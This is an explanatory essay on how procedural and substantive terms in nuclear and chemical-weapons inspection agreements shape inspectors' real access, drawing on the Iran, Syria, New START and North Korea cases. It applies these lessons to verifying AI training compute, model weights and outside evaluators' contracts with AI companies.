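# Procedural and substantive terms in inspection access agreements, and what they teach about verifying AI compute and model weights

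## What an inspection access agreement is

An inspection access agreement governs how an outside organisation (the inspecting body) examines a site, system or set of records belonging to a state or company (the host). It can be a treaty annex, an agreement between a government and an international agency, or a private contract. The best-developed examples come from nuclear energy, where the first arrangements date from 1959. Chemical weapons inspections have their own agreements, and researchers have proposed similar ones for advanced artificial intelligence.

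Some inspection access agreements settle only logistics, such as who receives the inspectors' letters and what language the host writes its reports in. Others give inspectors rights that apply even when the host would rather refuse. Most combine procedural terms, which decide only how an agreed visit runs, with substantive terms, which decide what inspectors may see, measure, take or report, and what happens if the host refuses. Readers can easily misjudge the mix, partly because the terms are spread across several documents of different rank, and not all of them are public.

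### The main inspecting bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It calls this checking "safeguards". Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can report a state to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, notes that decisions on sanctions and military force belong to the Council.

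The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the equivalent job for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectors make routine visits and watch states destroy their stockpiles. A member state can also ask them to carry out a challenge inspection at a place it chooses in another member's territory. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspecting body.

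The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNMOVIC replaced it in December 1999 and inspected sites in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. Council resolutions set both bodies' mandates, so Iraq had far less say over the terms than a state negotiating a treaty.

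### Why a host lets inspectors in, and what each side fears

Governments are reluctant to let foreign officials into their laboratories, so a host that agrees usually gets something in return. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear energy. Some states have requested safeguards agreements themselves. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, attributes most of these requests to pressure from supplier countries, which wanted proof that their exports served no military purpose. Argentina and Brazil wanted to reassure each other. In 1990 and 1991 they agreed to use their nuclear plants only for peaceful purposes, set up a joint inspectorate, and bring in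 the IAEA as well.

Even states with no obligation have accepted inspectors. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and does not require any of them to accept safeguards. All five have nonetheless offered some or all of their civil plants for inspection. One reason, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, was a worry that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Those industries could bear the burden more easily if their competitors were inspected too.

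The inspecting body fears being misled. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, as the IAEA recounts in its explanation of why it strengthened the system. Until then, the agency had concentrated on the material and activities that states declared, but counting declared material correctly does not reveal what a state has left off its list. In February 1992 the Board of Governors confirmed that the IAEA must verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. But the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says that the ordinary agreement offers only limited means of finding undeclared material. For this reason, the Board approved a model for a further protocol in 1997.

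The host fears for its secrets, commercial and military. The IAEA's template for comprehensive agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, contains a good deal to calm that fear:

- The agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns.
- A state can insist that inspectors study sensitive design drawings on its own premises, so that the drawings never travel to Vienna.
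- A state can ask for a special accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors can then balance what enters the zone against what leaves it.
- A state can object to any individual inspector, although repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board.

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear material, chiefly submarine propulsion. Under a separate rule that protects military secrets, a state may take material out of safeguards for such a use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers matters like timing and reporting and gives it no classified knowledge of the military activity.

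Each of these protections makes inspection less effective, because a zone that hides a trade secret can hide other things too. Wasil and colleagues found the same tension in biological weapons control, where the United States rejected a proposed verification method out of concern for proprietary information. They expect states to tolerate transparency in AI agreements roughly in proportion to the risk they perceive. That may be right, but the biological case fits the forecast poorly, since few weapons are more frightening and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

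### The layers of an access agreement

Access to a nuclear plant rests on a stack of documents, each more detailed than the one above it.

At the top are the IAEA's founding Statute and treaties such as the NPT. Under the Statute, inspectors are to have "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose work involves safeguarded items, as far as they need it for their task. Rockwood stresses that these provisions are not self-executing, meaning that they bind a state only once it consents to them in a further agreement. A country can therefore join the IAEA without accepting inspectors.

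A state gives that consent in a safeguards agreement, a treaty with the IAEA that the Board of Governors approves. These agreements take different forms, so two states under the same Statute can have quite different obligations to inspectors. The common form for states without nuclear weapons is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows INFCIRC/153. It covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities but limits routine inspections to "strategic points", the spots in a plant where inspectors can best measure material or place seals and cameras. An older form covers only listed items, such as one imported reactor and its fuel, and keeps the Statute's broad right of access to people, places and information.

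Many states have added an Additional Protocol, based on the 1997 model, to their safeguards agreements. A state cannot have the protocol without a safeguards agreement. The protocol expands the information the state must provide and the locations inspectors may visit.

Subsidiary arrangements sit below these treaties and spell out how the agreement works in practice. They have a general part for the whole country and a facility attachment for each plant. The IAEA's blank form, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), runs to 26 pages, and much of it covers addresses, report forms and deadlines. A state must report a suspected loss of nuclear material within 72 hours. The IAEA must send the state a summary of each inspection's results within 60 days, unless the facility attachment sets another limit.

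Some terms at this level are more than clerical, though. The facility attachment officially explains how procedures apply, but it also sets how often routine inspections take place and lists the strategic points, which determine where routine inspectors may go. Code 3.1, in the general part, is equally important because it sets the deadline for a state to tell the IAEA about a new plant. The old version required preliminary design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the building could be nearly finished. In 1992 the Board approved a change, and the modified code requires the information as soon as the state decides to build or to authorise construction. The IAEA and individual states put the change into effect by exchanging letters, so the agency gained years of warning without a treaty amendment.

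The last layer is the arrangements for a single visit. The template includes a model inspection assignment, the name of the office that grants inspectors' visas, and a certificate for samples. A failure in any of these can disrupt the visit. An inspector with every right in the Statute still needs a visa if the host requires one, so the model Additional Protocol includes measures to simplify visas and the approval of inspectors.

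Hosts and inspecting bodies do not always finish the lower layers on time. Under INFCIRC/153, both sides are to make every effort to bring the subsidiary arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement. In the meantime, the IAEA may apply the agreement's procedures. Until the strategic points are listed, inspectors checking the state's first declaration may go to any location where that declaration, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. A host that delays the details therefore leaves inspectors with fewer limits on where they can go. The IAEA may likewise apply the Additional Protocol's measures while any subsidiary arrangements are still being negotiated.

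### Which layers are public, and which prevails

The upper layers are public, including the Statute, the NPT and individual countries' safeguards agreements. Iran's agreement with the IAEA, for example, is published as INFCIRC/214 and repeats the template's clause on commercial secrets. The UK government has published its own Additional Protocol.

The subsidiary arrangements are confidential. Outsiders can read the blank form but not the completed version for a particular plant, though the plant's operator may be able to see it. In the United States, the nuclear regulator (the NRC) undertakes to give operators a reasonable opportunity to help develop their facility attachment and to send them a copy of the finished text. A general duty of secrecy covers records of individual visits. The IAEA may publish summary information if its Board decides to and the state agrees, but the template limits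 this to items such as approximate totals of each type of nuclear material and a list of facilities. An outside analyst who wants to know how much access inspectors have at a particular enrichment plant must therefore rely on the treaty texts and whatever the IAEA reports to its Board.

Under Article 1 of the Additional Protocol, the protocol prevails over the safeguards agreement where the two conflict. The paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 on subsidiary arrangements contain no such clause. It is still fairly safe to infer that these arrangements rank below the agreement, because they exist to carry it out, they need no Board approval, and the two sides can change them without changing the agreement.

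For routine inspections, the agreement refers to the strategic points listed in the subsidiary arrangements. A short list does not contradict the agreement, so the inference that the agreement prevails in a conflict does not settle how far routine access extends. Someone who reads only the public documents will know that routine access is limited, but not where the limits are.

### Private contracts

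Outside evaluators are organisations that examine AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. When an AI company lets one test its models, the two sides usually sign a contract with no treaty or statute above it. That contract alone creates any right of access, sets the limits and arranges the visit. If it doesn't cover some point, the evaluator usually has no broader text to rely on.

Enforcement also differs. Rockwood notes that national courts can settle a dispute over a private contract, but no standing court has jurisdiction over a dispute between the IAEA and a state. Safeguards agreements provide for arbitration instead, which nobody had used by 2013. An evaluator seems better off than the IAEA in this respect, although a court can enforce only what the company promised. The IAEA can also take a refusal to its Board of 35 governments and from there to the Security Council, while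 a private evaluator normally has no comparable body to turn to.

A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. If a privately owned nuclear plant turns inspectors away and the state does not get them in, the state breaches its safeguards agreement, because it is responsible for everyone under its jurisdiction. An AI company cannot make that kind of promise about a separate firm that owns the building where its computers run.

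### What there is to inspect in AI

Developers *train* an AI model by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software and hardware can run or modify the model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These operations run on AI accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at the same time, such as Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units. Large training runs need thousands of these chips with fast connections between them. Companies house the chips in data centres, which provide the electricity and cooling they need.

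Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed for 90 days. Over those 7.8 million seconds, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can count the chips in person, but has to establish the speed, the hours and the purpose of the work from records or measurements.

Weights are even harder to account for. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that material taken from a store is missing from it, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place.

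## The difference between procedural and substantive terms

Substantive terms are easy to tell from procedural ones in simple cases. "Inspectors may enter any building on the site" is substantive because it settles what inspectors are entitled to. "Inspectors will wear the helmets that the site provides" is procedural because it settles only how an agreed visit runs.

The IAEA separated procedural from substantive terms early on. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) contains model provisions for agreements with states. They first cover the approval of inspectors, visas, notice, escorts and routes of travel, and then, under a separate heading, "Rights of access and inspection". According to a covering memorandum, the model provisions, like the access provisions in the IAEA's Statute, bound a state only once an agreement included them.

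### Claims and permissions

People use the word "right" for several different legal relations. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives modern definitions. Two of these matter most for inspections:

- A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay them.
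- A has a *privilege* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. A driving licence gives its holder a privilege, which in this sense is simply a permission.

Suppose a company tells an inspector that she may look round its plant on Tuesday. This permission means she isn't trespassing when she walks in, but the company has no duty to unlock anything for her. If the company had signed a contract to admit her, she would have a claim, and keeping the gate shut would be a breach.

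Hohfeld's other two relations explain why some claims are harder to remove than others. A *power* is the ability to change someone's claims, duties or permissions. The IAEA exercises a power when it gives valid notice of a routine inspection, because the notice creates a duty to admit inspectors to a particular plant at a particular time. The company in the example also has a power, because it can withdraw its invitation. A party has an *immunity* when the other side lacks such a power. The IAEA template for comprehensive safeguards agreements creates an immunity by requiring both parties to consent to any amendment, so a state cannot rewrite its duties alone. This protection lasts only while the state stays in the NPT, because the agreement ends if the state leaves.

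Procedural terms can impose strict duties as well as grant permissions, so the difference between substantive and procedural terms is not simply the difference between claims and permissions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, obliges the host to arrange interpreters, transport, lodging, meals and medical care for inspectors, at the OPCW's expense. The inspectors have a claim to all of these, but only once there is a visit. If an agreement let the host refuse every visit, the host could honour each of those duties and never let anyone in. The important questions are therefore whether the inspecting body has a claim to the access itself and who has the power to initiate a visit.

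### Six questions to ask of an agreement

Six questions bring this out:

1. Who decides that a visit happens?
2. Where may inspectors go?
3. How soon?
4. What may they see and measure?
5. What may they take away and report?
6. What follows a refusal?

Each question needs an answer that still holds when the host refuses. Phrases like "as mutually agreed" and "subject to the host's approval" leave the decision to the host. So does a promise to settle the "modalities" (detailed arrangements) later. If the agreement doesn't address a question, the host is usually free to refuse because it has promised nothing. By contrast, the chemical annex gives inspectors a right to "unimpeded access to the inspection site" and lets them choose the items they inspect.

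An agreement that leaves all six answers to the host's consent is procedural, however long it is. Most real agreements settle some of the six questions and leave others to the host's consent, so the test is more useful for identifying the open questions than for classifying the whole document.

### Two agreements for the same plant

A state with a uranium enrichment plant could sign either of two agreements with an inspectorate, a 30-page Logistics Agreement or a one-page Rights Agreement. The Logistics Agreement names the airport, the hotel and the liaison officer, and it guarantees a car, an interpreter and a reply to every letter within five working days.

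| Question | Logistics Agreement | Rights Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a visit happens? | Both sides, for each visit | The inspectorate, by written notice |
| Where may inspectors go? | Areas on a programme that both sides approve | Any room inside the fence |
| How soon? | On a date that suits both sides | Within 24 hours of the notice |
| What may they see and measure? | Whatever the host chooses to show | Equipment, records and radiation levels |
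| What may they take away and report? | A report whose text the host approves | Dust samples, and findings for the treaty's council |
| What follows a refusal? | The two sides consult | The council hears within a day and can halt fuel deliveries |

A team arrives at the plant and comes to a locked room in the basement.

Under the Logistics Agreement, the team leader asks for the key to the locked room. The escort telephones the liaison officer, who says that the room isn't on the programme and that the inspectorate may propose it for the next visit. The host has broken no term of the agreement, and it gets the team back to the airport on time. The final report mentions the room only if the host approves the sentence.

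Under the Rights Agreement, the host has a duty to open the door. The escort objects that the room contains commercially secret machinery. The agreement is only a few sentences long, but one of them allows the host to cover the machines, provided the inspectors can still establish whether the room holds nuclear material. So the staff hang sheets over the control panels, and the inspectors go in with a radiation detector and swabs. If the host still refuses, the council hears about it the next day.

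Neither agreement can force a host to open the door, but a refusal is much more suspicious under the Rights Agreement. An honest host loses nothing by refusing under the Logistics Agreement, so its refusal reveals little. Under the Rights Agreement, an honest host is worse off if it refuses, and the managed-access sentence removes its best innocent reason for doing so. Refusal still isn't proof, because someone may have lost the key or an official may have panicked.

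If the Logistics Agreement also said that the host shall open any room within two hours of a request, the team could claim a right to enter the basement, but the host would still decide whether the team could come to the plant at all. The Rights Agreement does not mention visas, and without them the team may never reach the basement.

### Approval of individual inspectors

Approving inspectors is a procedural matter, but a host can use it to control how good the inspections are. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. They had unusual knowledge of enrichment technology and had worked at Iran's enrichment plants. Grossi condemned the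 step as disproportionate and unprecedented, but conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, not for anything the inspectors had done, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Two months later Grossi still called the exclusion a "very serious blow", as Reuters reported in *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

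Iran's written duty to admit inspectors to its enrichment plants had not changed. In Hohfeld's terms, the IAEA had a claim to inspect but no immunity against losing the inspectors best able to do it. Its remedy was to refer repeated refusals to the Board.

Other texts make this power harder to abuse. Thirteen European Union states signed an Additional Protocol in 1998, and the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to Safeguards Agreement* reproduces it. Under the ordinary safeguards template, an inspector needs the state's acceptance. Under the protocol, the inspector is approved unless a rejection arrives within three months, so a host can no longer block someone by failing to answer. The chemical annex goes further in several ways:

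- An objection to an inspector already on the list takes effect only after 30 days.
- Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone from that team.
- A state must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them.
- If refusals hamper the work, the Director-General must refer the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council.

Under the chemical rules, Iran could probably still have excluded the same people, but a month later. The rotation rule covers the number of inspectors, not their expertise, and none of these texts requires a host to give its reasons. The changes do prevent the crudest tactic, which is to wait for notice of an inspection and then reject the team's specialist.

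### Visas

Syria used its power to refuse visas in much the same way. The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team, which works with Syria on its declaration of chemical weapons, last held consultations with Syrian officials in February 2021. In September 2023 the OPCW was still failing to arrange another round, according to the United Nations' *Efforts Remain Unsuccessful in Organizing Consultations with Syria*. The UN Security Council heard in 2022 that Syria had repeatedly refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. Syria's representative had argued that the expert was not objective and was easy to replace, according to the United Nations' 2021 summary of a debate.

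A host needs some protection against a biased inspector. But when the OPCW proposed a limited round of talks in Beirut, where no one needed a Syrian visa, Syria still made the expert's exclusion a condition for taking part, the United Nations reported. This suggests that Syria objected to the expert and used the visa requirement to keep that person out.

Visa clauses differ in how firmly they bind the host. The IAEA template calls for visas "as quickly as possible", so a slow host is not in breach on any particular day. The 1998 protocol sets a limit of one month and requires visas to last at least a year. The chemical annex allows 30 days and requires two years. The strictest clause, in the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, gives the host 48 hours from the application, though that treaty is not yet in force. A firm deadline entitles inspectors to a visa instead of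 leaving it to the host's discretion, so the clause helps determine who decides whether a visit happens.

Syria's case also shows that a claim can achieve little by itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that its 2013 resolution required Syria to give immediate and unfettered access to everyone the OPCW designated. The obligation gave officials something definite to report to the Council, but Syria continued to refuse to let the expert into Damascus.

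### Escorts, transport, equipment and working hours

Hosts nearly always have a right to accompany inspectors. The IAEA's 1961 provisions, its later template, the 1998 protocol and the chemical annex all add that escorts must not delay or impede the inspectors. Without that condition, a host could stop a visit by having no escort available. Escorts can also affect what inspectors learn. Under the chemical annex, inspectors may interview any of a plant's staff, but only with the host's representatives present, so an employee with something awkward to say may well keep quiet.

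The 1961 provisions required inspectors to use whatever points of entry, routes and means of travel the host state designated, and set no limit on how long the journey could take. The chemical annex still lets the host choose the points of entry, but inspectors must be able to reach any inspection site from at least one of them within 12 hours. The host must also approve the flight plan of an inspection aircraft at least three hours before it leaves its last airfield abroad.

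Inspectors' transport became a public dispute in August 2022, when Russia barred American inspectors from the nuclear weapons facilities covered by New START, a 2010 treaty between the two countries. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) quotes the Russian foreign ministry's complaint that Washington wanted inspections on terms that gave it "unilateral advantages". The ministry pointed out that normal flights between the countries had stopped and that American allies had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). American inspectors faced no such obstacle. A State Department spokesperson answered that the restrictions did not prevent Russian inspections in the United States, the Arms Control Association reported.

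If Russia was right, the treaty had a gap, because an agreement between two states cannot oblige neighbouring states to open their airspace. But Russia did not need to win this argument to exempt its facilities from inspection. DFNC's *Temporary Measures* identifies the clause that Russia invoked, which lets the inspected side temporarily exempt facilities "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". This clause is a substantive term that favours the host, and Russia gave the dispute over flights as its reason for using it.

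It matters who writes the list of approved equipment. Under the chemical annex, the host may not restrict any approved equipment that the OPCW considers necessary. All the member states together approve the list, and the host may only check at the border that each item matches its description. The IAEA template gives inspectors weaker rights. They may arrange to use their own measuring equipment, but they can install it, or put seals on containers, only if the state has agreed to this in the subsidiary arrangements. So a substantive question, whether a camera keeps recording after the inspectors leave, depends on the lowest-ranking document, which is confidential.

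Restrictions on visiting hours can also lengthen the notice a host receives. Under the 1998 protocol, visits take place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the plant's working week starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, the host has 64 hours before anyone arrives. The extra time may make no difference to a search for uranium dust, which is hard to clean away completely, but it could matter a great deal if the evidence is easy to move.

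In all these cases, a term's effect depends on what happens when the host withholds the item. The term does little harm if the visit goes ahead anyway or if someone other than the host decides what happens next. If the visit stops, the host has a veto, whatever heading the clause appears under.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Some real terms fall between procedural and substantive, and a sceptic could say this undermines the distinction. The 1998 protocol gives inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site without qualification. For certain other locations, however, a state that is "unable" to provide access need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. This gives the agency more than a permission but less than a firm claim. The IAEA template contains an odder hybrid. In unusual circumstances the agency may seek access beyond the routine limits,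 but it obtains that access "in agreement with the State", which sounds like pure consent.

The strength of a right comes in degrees, as the sceptic says, and so do the consequences of violating it. A right that nobody will ever enforce is worth little more than an invitation. But one fairly clear test for any term is whether the host's refusal settles the matter. Under the hybrid clause it does not, because the dispute can go to arbitration. If the Board decides that action by the state is essential and urgent, it can also call on the state to act without delay, even during the arbitration. Under the invented Logistics Agreement, the refusal does settle the matter, and the host has complied with everything it signed. Some clauses will remain hard to classify, which is a reason to apply the test clause by clause rather than abandon it.

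### When a procedural agreement is enough

Another objection is that this view undervalues logistics. Inspectors cannot use a right of access without visas, transport and someone to meet them at the gate, and an afternoon spent arranging these may improve access more than another broad treaty clause. A related argument comes from history. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments can close its gaps when they have the political will.

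The practical half of this argument is plainly true, but the historical half supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. The early systems covered few things, but they gave inspectors real rights over those things, and Baker recommends a first system with "authorities and precedents". Later negotiators can widen a narrow right. An agreement made up only of courtesies may usefully build trust and teach both sides how to run a visit, but it leaves the hardest bargaining for later. It can also lead outsiders to think that someone is checking when the host is choosing what to show.

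So the value of a procedural agreement depends on which rights the host has already accepted. If a treaty already gives inspectors a right of access, a purely procedural text can be all that is still needed. It doesn't need to grant entry to the plant, and a host that exploits a gap in the logistics is still in breach of the treaty. The host also gains little by dragging out talks about paperwork if inspectors can start work in the meantime, as they can under the Additional Protocol.

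The underlying right has to cover the site in question, and the new text must not replace it. Suppose a treaty lets inspectors visit on 24 hours' notice, and a later document provides for visits "at times agreed between the parties". The host will argue that the later document changed the rule. One sentence stating that nothing in the new text limits existing rights would answer this. Without it, the inspecting body may have given up its right to visit on 24 hours' notice in exchange for a scheduled visit. The September 2025 agreement on inspections in Iran rested on an existing safeguards agreement, although Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) noted that the new agreement set no date for the inspectors' return.

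Without an underlying right of access, inspectors depend on the host's continuing consent. An outside evaluator is usually in this position if its contract with an AI company doesn't mention access. A voluntary visit can still produce good evidence about whatever the host chooses to show. It is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong elsewhere, because the host chose where the inspectors looked and could have ended the visit before they reached anything it wanted to hide.

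## Which sites inspectors may visit, and who decides

The scope of an access agreement is the set of places it covers, and the trigger is the decision that starts a visit. An inspecting body needs some control over both. If inspectors may enter any building but only by invitation, the host can empty a building before inviting them. Letting them arrive whenever they like, but only at listed buildings, leaves the host free to do its secret work somewhere else.

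Under the IAEA's rules, the further inspectors want to go from declared nuclear material, the harder it is for the agency to start the visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none seems ever to have done so. The other members can hardly stop such an inspection.

### Ad hoc and routine inspections

The IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template known as INFCIRC/153, provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections.

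The IAEA carries out ad hoc inspections mostly at the start of safeguards in a state, to check the state's first declaration of its nuclear material and any changes since. Later, it uses them to examine material leaving or entering the country. Inspectors may visit any location indicated by the declaration and, for shipments, the location given in the state's notification.

Once the two sides have listed a plant's strategic points, routine inspections replace the earlier, broader ones and cover only those points and the accounting records. The template requires that the points together yield all the information safeguards need "under normal conditions". That qualification matters because, in an enrichment plant that runs as declared, measuring what goes in and what comes out will account for the uranium but reveal very little about a workshop across the yard that the operator never connected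 to the declared process.

Limiting inspectors to strategic points made more sense in 1972 than it may seem to now. INFCIRC/153 extended safeguards from listed items to a country's whole fuel cycle, so inspectors could enter more plants, although they saw less of each one. The IAEA described the new system to its General Conference as one that verifies material at "certain strategic points".

The IAEA decides when to make routine inspections, up to a yearly limit on inspection time in each country. Each reactor adds one sixth of an inspector's year to the limit. An inspector's year is 300 days under the template, so a country with ten reactors must accept up to 500 inspector-days a year for them. Because the limit is national, the agency can spend more time at one reactor and less at another. A state that objects to inspections being concentrated at one reactor can ask for consultations,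 but it has no veto.

### Special inspections

The IAEA needs a special inspection to go beyond the strategic points or to do more than the routine budget allows. It may seek one if the state reports an unusual event, such as a possible loss of material, or if the IAEA considers the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the agency to do its job. The IAEA makes that second judgement itself, so it can start the process without a report from the state.

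The IAEA and the state must consult at once, and the state must then agree before inspectors can access extra locations. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration, and the IAEA's Board of Governors can demand urgent action.

The Board may also report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. It does not have to win the dispute over access first or show that any material was diverted, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. A state that keeps inspectors out may therefore give the Board grounds to refer it.

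### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea tested these clauses within a year of its safeguards agreement entering into force on 10 April 1992. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, described what followed in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

North Korea had declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples suggested several operations. The declared plutonium also did not match the nuclear waste they analysed, which suggested that North Korea had other plutonium it had not declared and other waste it had not shown them. Blix compared the two to mismatched gloves, which meant there ought to be another pair somewhere. The inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

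A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA therefore looked for the waste, and two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre stood out. Two IAEA officials had gone inside one of them by invitation in September 1992, when they saw some military equipment and their hosts told them the building had one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that strongly suggested waste disposal. The other site had the obvious layout of a waste store. Further pictures showed that it had been covered with earth and planted with trees, and that its road had been removed.

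At a meeting that began on 30 November 1992, Blix asked to visit both sites and take samples. He relied on an earlier invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister because he thought this would be less dramatic than a special inspection. The minister did not refuse, but they reached no agreement. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, naming the two sites and listing the inconsistencies. Six days later, North Korea did not accept the request, replying that the sites were military and not nuclear.

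The Board saw the satellite pictures in closed session and on 25 February called on North Korea to give access. In the words of a later IAEA report, it decided that access was "essential and urgent", the test for demanding action while a dispute is still open. North Korea answered that a military exercise in South Korea had created a state of "semi-war", and on 12 March announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, found that the IAEA could not verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons, and referred the case to the Security Council.

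The Board could do little more. The IAEA's Statute also allows it to cut off assistance and suspend a member's rights, but gives it no means of forcing entry to a building. Blix told the Council that safeguards needed its backing wherever a state resisted. By December 1993 the IAEA was reporting that it had made no inspections in North Korea since September and that safeguards had deteriorated further.

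The special inspection request failed to get inspectors into the two sites, but it changed the consequences of refusal. In December 1992 North Korea could leave an informal request unanswered with little legal consequence. After the formal request of 9 February 1993, the same silence led in 51 days to a formal finding of non-compliance. The value of such a finding depends on what the Security Council does with it, which no access agreement can settle.

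### Complementary access under the Additional Protocol

The 1997 model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) gives the IAEA a form of access between a routine inspection and a special one. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the agency's staff in 1995 separated the improvements they could make under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. A committee with representatives of 61 states then spent four sessions drafting a protocol to provide it.

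The result is "complementary access". Under Articles 4 and 5 of the model text (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the reason the IAEA needs for a visit depends on the kind of place it wants to see.

| Place | Reason the IAEA needs | If the state is "unable" to give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site; uranium mines; declared holdings of raw uranium, exempted material or certain wastes | None specific: it may choose places selectively, to make sure that nothing is undeclared | No exception |
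| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that the plant is decommissioned | No exception |
| Other declared locations, such as fuel-cycle laboratories that hold no nuclear material | A question about the state's declarations, or an inconsistency in them | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Anywhere else that the IAEA specifies, at first only for environmental samples | The same | The same, at neighbouring locations or by other means |

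Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to verify the state's expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so the agency cannot work through every declared building in turn. But it can visit a building on a nuclear site, such as a workshop, without first suspecting anything. This gives inspectors much broader access than strategic points alone.

The host state partly determines how large a site is, because the protocol defines a site as the area the state marks out in its design information. The state's choice is limited, since the definition also covers buildings at the same location that provide essential services, including waste stores and certain laboratories. But a building a few hundred metres outside the fence may fall into the last row of the table, where the IAEA must have a question to resolve and must normally hear the state's explanation before requesting access. It may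 skip hearing the explanation first only if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

The terms in the table depend heavily on the word "unable", which the protocol doesn't define. When the drafting began, the Board's chairman spoke of states' need to respect their constitutional obligations, presumably thinking of cases such as a government that cannot lawfully force its way into private premises. But a government with something to hide could also claim to be unable to give access. It would still have to offer some alternative, and samples taken next door can be informative if the suspect plant sheds uranium dust. They would be much less useful for checking a well-sealed room or detecting weapons research that involves no nuclear material.

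The conditions are stricter still for wide-area environmental sampling, the protocol's term for sampling across a whole region. The IAEA may not ask for it until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection of any facility or location under another member's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the site has been declared, and to have it conducted "anywhere without delay". The OPCW's own staff cannot start a challenge inspection, so this broad right is useful only if a government is willing to make an accusation.

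The request then moves quickly:

1. The requesting state sends it to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council at the same time, with the information behind its concern.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparations.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. This takes three quarters of all its members, and neither the accusing nor the accused state takes part in the decision.
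4. If the Council doesn't stop it, the team goes. The Director-General writes its mandate, which must conform to the request.

The Council may stop a request only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. A member's belief that the accused state is innocent is not a proper ground for voting against the inspection.

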